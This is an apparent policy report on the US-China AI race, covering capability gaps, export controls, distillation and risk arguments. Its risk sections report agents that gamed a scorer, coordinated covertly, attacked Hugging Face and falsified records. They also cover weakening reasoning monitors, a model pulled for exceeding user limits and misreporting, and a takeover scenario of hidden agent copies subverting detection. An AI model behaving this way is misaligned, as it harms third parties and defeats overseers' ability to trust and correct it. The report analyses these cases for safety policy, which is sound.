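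US government testers at CAISI estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind in spring 2026, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on familiar public tests but far below it on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. CAISI works for one of the two competing countries, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

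CAISI's ratings also show how large an eight-month gap can be. CAISI rates models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. It rated GPT-5.5 at 460 points above V4 Pro, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a shorter lag for cyber operations in July 2026. It found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months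 behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks, where it had to keep following a plan for much longer. The networks had no active defenders. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether such models will match the large jump that two American models made in April.

### Open models and Chinese models

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, as do many of the figures people quote about China. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

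These numbers are an unreliable measure of China's distance from the United States. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but the gap between open and closed models depends on what companies choose to publish. If OpenAI released its best model for download tomorrow, that gap would vanish, although the model would still be American. The gap might widen if Moonshot kept its next model private, even if China had caught up. Some good Chinese models are already closed. In the Arena ratings from March, the top Chinese model was ByteDance's closed Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, ten points above the best open-weight model.

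Estimates of either kind leave out models that only their developers can test. An American developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so the real lead could be longer than release dates suggest, though a Chinese developer could do the same. Politicians tend to hear the lower estimates. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind.

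### Money, chips and power

The American lead looks much larger in private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* points out that China's state investment funds complicate this comparison. In March 2025, for example, Beijing announced a fund expected to raise about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) for AI, robotics and other technologies over 20 years, or only about $7 billion a year.

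Spending on compute is more informative than the number of data centres. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk, but this count gives a small server hall the same weight as a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

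China has abundant electricity but too few chips to make full use of it in training models, so for now the chip shortage hurts China more than the electricity helps. This could change if Chinese factories learn to make good chips in large numbers, or if American developers run short of electricity.

### What is China's government trying to do?

The Chinese government's most detailed public plan is about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a policy of spreading AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. They call for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and set no target for AGI. Beijing also encourages developers to build small, cheap models for the country's factories, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents,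 company disclosures and government documents, reported in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's aim. Chief executives want to impress investors and recruits, so such statements are weak evidence of what a company will achieve but fairly good evidence of what it's trying to do.

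The Chinese government's statements about AGI are ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second could mean little more than chatbots. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is moving towards a real push for AGI, but mentions this only in passing.

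Specialists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Brookings, as the previous section mentioned, describes China as running several AI races that differ from the American one. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University draw the opposite conclusion from projects like those in AI Plus. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they argue that China is using Wuhan as a testbed for an alternative route to AGI, in which AI learns from being embedded in factories and public life. If they are right, China's effort to spread AI may also be a way of pursuing AGI.

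Most likely, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government welcomes this but cares more about factories, growth and self-sufficiency. Beijing has not announced anything like a crash programme, but it could start one quickly and might not announce it.

### Export controls

The United States has tried to influence the lead mainly by keeping advanced chips from China. This takes officials' time but little government money, and American chip companies lose sales.

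US export controls on AI chips began in 2022 and for a long time had little effect. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a slower chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the rules. In May 2023 Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* gave an industry estimate that the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks. The H800 was still better than what Chinese companies had before. Tencent expected it to cut the training time of its largest system from 11 days to four.

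Washington took about a year to ban the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Many people concluded that export controls had failed. But Swanson and Tobin also report, in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, the view of Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at RAND, that a quicker ban would certainly have made the model harder to build. Because the loophole stayed open for about a year, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what tight controls would do.

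Chinese developers also rented chips in other countries, especially in South-East Asia. On 19 November 2026, the US government restricted this practice by requiring data centres outside the United States to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Early reports suggest that the rule may considerably delay some developers' models. Reuters' sources, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said that Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip to early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

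If Moonshot's next model arrives six months late, as its estimate suggests, and American developers keep their pace, the company would fall about six months further behind, roughly doubling the present lag. But China's national lag depends on its best developer, and others are less exposed to the rule. Alibaba, which also rents a lot of computing abroad, says it is training its next models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). The estimates of delay also come from anonymous sources, and some were made only days after the rule took effect.

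The controls may also become less effective over time, because they push Chinese developers toward domestic chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Lin that he expects the gap to widen soon, but that the shift to domestic chips could later leave China less vulnerable to American pressure. An opinion column in Hindustan Times defends the earlier policy of letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, arguing that it kept their business away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let Washington watch some of the data that passed through.

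Export controls mostly affect the training of large models. The Korea Times reports that Chinese firms that build AI into their products have noticed little effect so far. The controls could therefore lengthen the American lead at the frontier while having little effect on China's AI Plus program. That would satisfy people who fear Chinese superintelligence but disappoint those who worry about Chinese industry.

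### Stopping the copyists

Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, helps explain how Chinese companies stay so close with a tenth of the compute. It takes little data. According to NDTV, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and produced 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, which is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but a developer needs its own discoveries to overtake the leader, and the companies with the most compute can run the most experiments.

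American companies have done most of the work to stop distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns. The US government has made public accusations and raised the matter with Chinese officials, who defended distillation as a standard technique. The companies' safeguards seem to be having some effect, since one of Reuters' sources attributed part of Z.ai's delay to them. But another source said Moonshot had switched to models from Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

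A government could help by getting all its frontier developers to share warnings and block the same accounts. This would cost little, and a company acting alone can't stop someone who is copying models from moving to a competitor.

### Public research and the Genesis Mission

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced just over $320 million for the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to use AI in science. The results might eventually help with chips and energy.

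The programme is probably too small to matter much for staying ahead of China in frontier models. Its main effect could be indirect, if frontier developers get data they cannot buy elsewhere. Scientific data would help most with scientific tasks, though.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This report calls that superintelligence. Under the proposal, the government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

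The Commission cannot make Congress act. Two years later there is still no such project, although Trump's order on the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

The one real advantage of a central project is that the government could prevent much duplicated work by pooling companies' chips and findings. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, and rivals must often repeat each other's work because they keep their results secret. But merging companies that distrust one another might take longer than the present lead lasts. A single project would also rely on one set of ideas, and a spy would need to get into only one place.

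RAND used an exercise called Two Moonshots to study how officials might react if the question became urgent. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Participants played the president's senior advisers in a meeting chaired by a simulated national security adviser. They first heard from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company told them that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

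The participants had trouble judging whether either claim was true, and wanted the government to be able to find out for itself. They often recommended investment, looser energy rules and giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how aggressive to be. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted strong measures that would bypass normal government procedures, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead to reach an understanding with China.

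An exercise like this is useful evidence of how officials might decide, but it cannot show whether a moonshot would work, because its organisers invent the Chinese programme and its timetable. Under time pressure, the participants' recommendations depended heavily on beliefs about AGI that nobody in the room could check. A government that wants to avoid starting a crash programme by mistake should therefore build technical expertise before a crisis. That expertise would be useful whichever side of the argument is right.

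### Does state support decide the outcome?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Genesis Mission's $320 million in about four hours. The hypothetical Chinese moonshot in RAND's exercise costs $200 billion, less than a third of the companies' planned total. Epoch AI describes the American data-centre boom as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

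The comparison somewhat understates how much public money matters, because much of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud services, advertising systems and other things largely unrelated to frontier AI, while a government could put all its money into one goal. Still, a $10 billion subsidy would add only 1.4% to what these four companies already planned to spend, and nothing if they would have bought the same chips anyway.

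American public money is therefore unlikely to decide who is first. Rules have more influence, because a government can withhold things that money cannot replace. The November rule on overseas data centres may set some Chinese developers back by as much time as they already lag, with almost no public spending. At home, the government controls permits and access to the electricity grid, which may limit even well-funded developers. It can also help them protect their models from theft, which could otherwise easily erase a longer lead.

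State support could matter more in China, where developers have less private money and cannot freely buy the best chips. The government cannot buy those chips for them either, but it can pay for chip factories for years before they make a profit, which few private investors would do. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is much less sure about later years.

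The lead may also change for reasons that neither government controls. Recursive self-improvement would favour the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the effect was noticeable at best, but expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the American lead could widen without any new subsidy or state project.

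## The argument from risk, premise by premise

People who oppose a race to superintelligence mostly reject the last premise of the competition argument, that going faster adds less danger than losing. Their own argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could act in ways that people are unable to correct.
2. Developers cannot yet verify what a highly capable AI system will do.
3. Automated AI research could advance faster than people can oversee it.
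4. Some failures would be impossible to undo.

They conclude that a state should not aim at superintelligence until these conditions change.

The conclusion depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. If people could always correct a superintelligence, a badly behaved one would do damage, but its makers could repair it. If developers could verify its behaviour in advance, they would know not to switch on a dangerous one. And if they could undo every failure, they could build it, see what went wrong and try again, as engineers did with aircraft. Premise 3 mainly affects when a government has to act. If progress is slow, it can keep superintelligence as a long-term aim and demand proof of safety before each step. If progress is fast, developers may take the next step before anyone has checked the last one, so the government has to stop them earlier.

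These premises are easier to accept than those of the competition argument because they are only about what could happen. But a possible danger justifies waiting only if it is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks, including the chance that a rival develops superintelligence first.

Some developers already accept part of the conclusion. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). This statement covers only deployment, but a system can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

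### Three separate dangers

In a loss of control, the AI system itself causes harm that nobody intends. A country does not remove this danger by winning the race, because it would then be running the system. A lead would help only if the country used it to work on safety, and competition discourages that.

Misuse requires a human attacker and an AI system that does roughly what the attacker wants. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that AI may help people engineer pathogens. Winning the race helps more against misuse, because the winner can repair its own systems first, and Pachocki considers defence the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But attackers can steal a model, or wait some months for a comparable one that anyone can download.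 Pachocki also expects misuse and loss of control to become harder to tell apart, since an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator wanted.

Concentration of power is a danger even if the system works perfectly and no outsider gets hold of it. Pachocki worries about a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts. A ruler who could do without those experts would not have to fear that they will refuse an order. A government that won a decisive strategic advantage would also be free of restraint by foreign rivals, so victory may make this danger worse. The same is true of a company that wins, unless its government is still strong enough to regulate it.

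Better alignment could also concentrate power, because it makes AI more obedient to whoever gives the orders. Some critics think concentration of power is the only one of the three dangers worth worrying about. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and fears the people who control the technology. Surveillance and automated propaganda already work without superintelligence, so this danger would remain even if superintelligence never arrives.

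### Can people still correct today's systems?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days.

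Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone. Some of their exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve, and many agents given these exercises looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a cheat, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. METR thinks this was the main motive for the attack. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to fool.

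The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on their message board. Others ran experiments that could make them fail their own exercise, because the group would learn from the result. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

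The attack shows that a large group of capable agents can adopt an aim that their developer never gave them and pursue it against outsiders. But the loss of control was only partial. Although OpenAI failed to contain the agents, their activity subsided within days, and enough records survived for investigators to reconstruct most of what happened. The agents' aim of getting a pass mark was also modest. A superintelligence that behaved the same way would be much harder to correct, but we can't tell from the attack whether one would behave that way. According to Pachocki, the agents ignored some limits from their training but respected the one against manipulating people. Better training might extend that restraint to more situations, but a more capable system might also get better at hiding what it does.

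Poor security explains some of what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the model mainly responsible was a research model used only internally, and that the models were running under reduced safeguards. A publicly released model would have faced more restrictions. OpenAI also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

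There have been many other incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system, a packaging service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. They also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, and posted users' images to photo-sharing sites in more than 50 instances. Anthropic has disclosed incidents too, including the visa applications that became the Super Intelligence Force's first case.

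The count of 44 is hard to interpret without knowing how many millions of tasks agents completed without trouble. It also depends on which companies look for incidents and disclose them. But it does show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event and that more than one company has the problem.

### Can developers verify what a system will do?

Nobody can calculate a frontier model's behaviour in advance, as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. Training produces that behaviour, and, as Pachocki admits, there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so developers rely on testing.

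A model that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail 0.3% of the time, since a model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. That may be tolerable for a chatbot, but developers of a system that could do irreversible harm would need far more tests. Those tests would also have to resemble real use, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then.

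OpenAI's main answer has been to read its models' reasoning. The models reason in words before they act, and a monitor can check those words for bad intentions. The method works best if OpenAI never rewards or punishes the reasoning, since a model that expects punishment for bad thoughts could learn to conceal them. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without putting it into words. He hopes to find remedies, such as monitors that also look at the model's internal activity, but he expects limited confidence in monitoring to slow progress more and more.

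OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to improve a product, provided that the first failure is small enough to learn from.

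In the investigation of the July attack, the transcripts were so long that METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the kind they were investigating. The team had seen no specific case of Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have noticed, according to Platformer. If people need AI to check AI even now, verifying a superintelligence will require a checker they can already trust.

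In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable in describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

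This case supports both sides. OpenAI's tests caught the problem and the company gave up a commercial release, which is what a cautious developer should do. But OpenAI did not know what had caused the problem. It plans to find out, and to use the same base model for later versions. According to Pachocki, GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than the model before it. Alignment can therefore improve in one version and get worse in the next, so a government could not assume that it will improve along with capability.

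### Can oversight keep up with automated research?

OpenAI claims that its researchers now get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Research speeds up by less than the total increase in labour, because more labour doesn't shorten every part of it. Suppose that a day of machine work is worth as much as a day of human work, and that a research project used to spend half its time on labour and half on waiting for experiments. Labour now takes 1/4.1 of the time it used to, and the experiments take as long as before, so the project runs 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4.1), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even with unlimited machine labour, it could run only twice as fast.

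This may help explain why Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 found no sustained doubling of research speed, even though AI was already doing much of the company's work. The strong form of premise 3, in which AI systems improve one another faster than anyone can follow, had not come true by then. But the limit in the example could change, because AI could shorten the wait by designing experiments that need less compute or by choosing better ones.

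*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, gives another reason for doubt, citing two case studies in August which suggested that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Pachocki still has "a strong expectation", based on OpenAI's internal results, that progress could continue at the present speed into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check those results, and OpenAI has an interest in impressing investors, although in the same essay Pachocki argues that no laboratory can responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer.

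Oversight can fall behind well before any explosion in research speed. If a team has four times as much work to review as before, it must either review a smaller share of it or let AI do the reviewing. The first option leaves errors undiscovered, and the second only works if premise 2 is false. A developer could keep pace by making researchers wait for the reviewers, but it would then lose some of the speed it wanted from automating the research.

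### Failures that nobody could undo

Some irreversible failures are ordinary. A developer cannot take back a model once a thief has copied it, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. The most extreme claim is that people could permanently lose control of their own future to AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of such a loss "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

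AI agents could take over even though people can switch programs off, because the takeover could begin unnoticed inside the AI company. Agents would first keep copies of themselves running there without permission and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. The unaware staff would keep adding compute and training better models, which the hidden agents could influence. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents would gain control of its research. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on the company's models by then, switching them off might no longer be realistic.

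Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the July attack felt more than halfway to a takeover of this sort. That is a judgement, since there is no scale for measuring it, and the second half may be much harder than the first. The July agents cooperated and began to falsify records, but they did not take over a company or an army. At every later stage, somebody might notice a strange bill, a missing log or a machine running when it should have been idle. Still, the argument requires that people could miss their last chance to intervene without realising it, not that every step is likely.

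A government can make premise 4 less likely to hold by keeping AI out of the command of weapons, maintaining ways to run essential services without AI, and making developers prove that they can shut their systems down. These measures would be useful even if superintelligence is never built, but they take time to put in place, and none of them would bring back a stolen model.

### What probability do researchers give?

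AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those invited by mistake.

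One question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Combining three versions of the question gave 1,489 answers, with this spread:

| Probability given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% |
| 10% or more, but below 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. In the 2023 survey the median was 5%. The median's doubling in a year may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next.

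The survey's sample may also be skewed. People who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2042. Asked when all occupations could be automated, they gave the same chance by 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close together. If wording can shift a forecast by 56 years, the 10% figure should not be treated as a measurement.

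Estimates by well-known individuals vary more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it at more than 10% within a decade, according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the risk to a coin toss, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says the risk is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

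Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving and Nanda as part of a series. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them. The series shows that some insiders are very worried, but it doesn't show how many.

A newer but much smaller poll, by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, surveyed 103 researchers. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected a bad one. These views are compatible, because someone can expect a good outcome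 and still find a disaster plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. They are right that there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. But a government that ignores the numbers still has to act on some view of the risk, and if it goes as fast as possible, it is assuming the risk is small. The Indian Express column also questions the numbers but still argues for precaution, since people can protect their ability to intervene without first agreeing on the odds of extinction. In the survey, a risk of 10% was a common estimate among people who publish AI research, many of whom don't work on safety.

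### Alexandr Wang's warning

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to it. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. Wang runs a laboratory with "Superintelligence" in its name, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, though warning about a product's power can also advertise it.

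Wang thinks AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, and lacks only know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experiments. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed on 20 November to have found with Claude. The proof has passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. If it holds up, it is impressive evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence about other fields, because a computer can check each step of a proof, while a new drug or a military plan has to work in the world. The intentions of the system that helped to find the proof are also much harder to verify, because a computer can't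 check them step by step.

Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to require it. Wang later pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and added that Mark Zuckerberg wants laboratories to use most of their compute to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg's idea is a real proposal, but without a limit that outsiders can check, a company could still use a large amount of compute for self-improvement and describe it as the smaller share.

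### Doubts about capability and danger

Some of the best-known sceptics think current methods will not produce superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text teaches a model too little about the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike their training examples, and that more compute will not fix this. Many researchers share some of these doubts. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought even AGI would need a fundamental discovery, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods were enough.

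People who worry about the risk can reply that somebody may make the discovery, perhaps with the help of AI. Pachocki adds that AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, because it only has to surpass people at enough of them. Hacking is the obvious example. Marcus's point can also support caution, since an agent that fails unpredictably is a poor choice for running a power grid. But if he and LeCun are right, the dangers of the next few years come from flawed but powerful software, and governments can address those with security rules and liability.

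The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will change the world, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the large effects to take decades, because so much has to go right between a new capability and its use in the economy. This delay would give institutions time to adapt.

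The incidents of 2026 tested this view, and Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they gave too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They still think that specific defences against specific dangers work better than treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They put more trust in control, which limits what an agent can do even if it is misaligned, than in further work on alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

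Kapoor and Narayanan also see the attack as evidence that trouble arrives gradually. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, so the public found out and reacted strongly. This is a good reply to anyone who expects no chance to respond after the first serious warning. Opponents answer that future agents may hide better, and that METR's team was already unsure whether it could trust its AI assistants. A remedy existed, but that is only partly reassuring because one of the world's leading developers had not applied it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

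In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment in its models as low, which counts against claims that current systems are about to take over. But the company was judging its own products, and a low risk from the models of that time gives a government little evidence about the risk from a far more capable system.

Another objection is that caution can also harm people. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because the same models that could design a virus could also help to develop a vaccine. Stopping all AI research would sacrifice such benefits. But the argument from risk applies to superintelligence, and governments could fund vaccine research with less capable models in the meantime. By waiting, they would lose only the benefits that superintelligence could safely provide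 and those models couldn't.

The sceptics' view that progress will be slow does not give states much reason to race either. If AI takes decades to transform the economy, a state loses little by taking the time to test its frontier models.

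## When racing is worth its risk: models and a worked example

The arguments from competition and from risk could both be right, since defeat by a rival and loss of control may both be terrible. A government therefore has to work out which danger changes more when it speeds up, and the answer depends partly on what the rival does. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, whose results depend on other people's choices. A game theorist lists each side's options, puts a value on every outcome and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no side would want to change on its own.

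The numbers in these models are mostly guesses, so a government can't rely on a model to decide what to do, though it can use one to find out which guesses matter to the decision.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

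A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, which sets how much skill matters. If μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by cutting its precautions.

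Suppose first that none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and lowering safety only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

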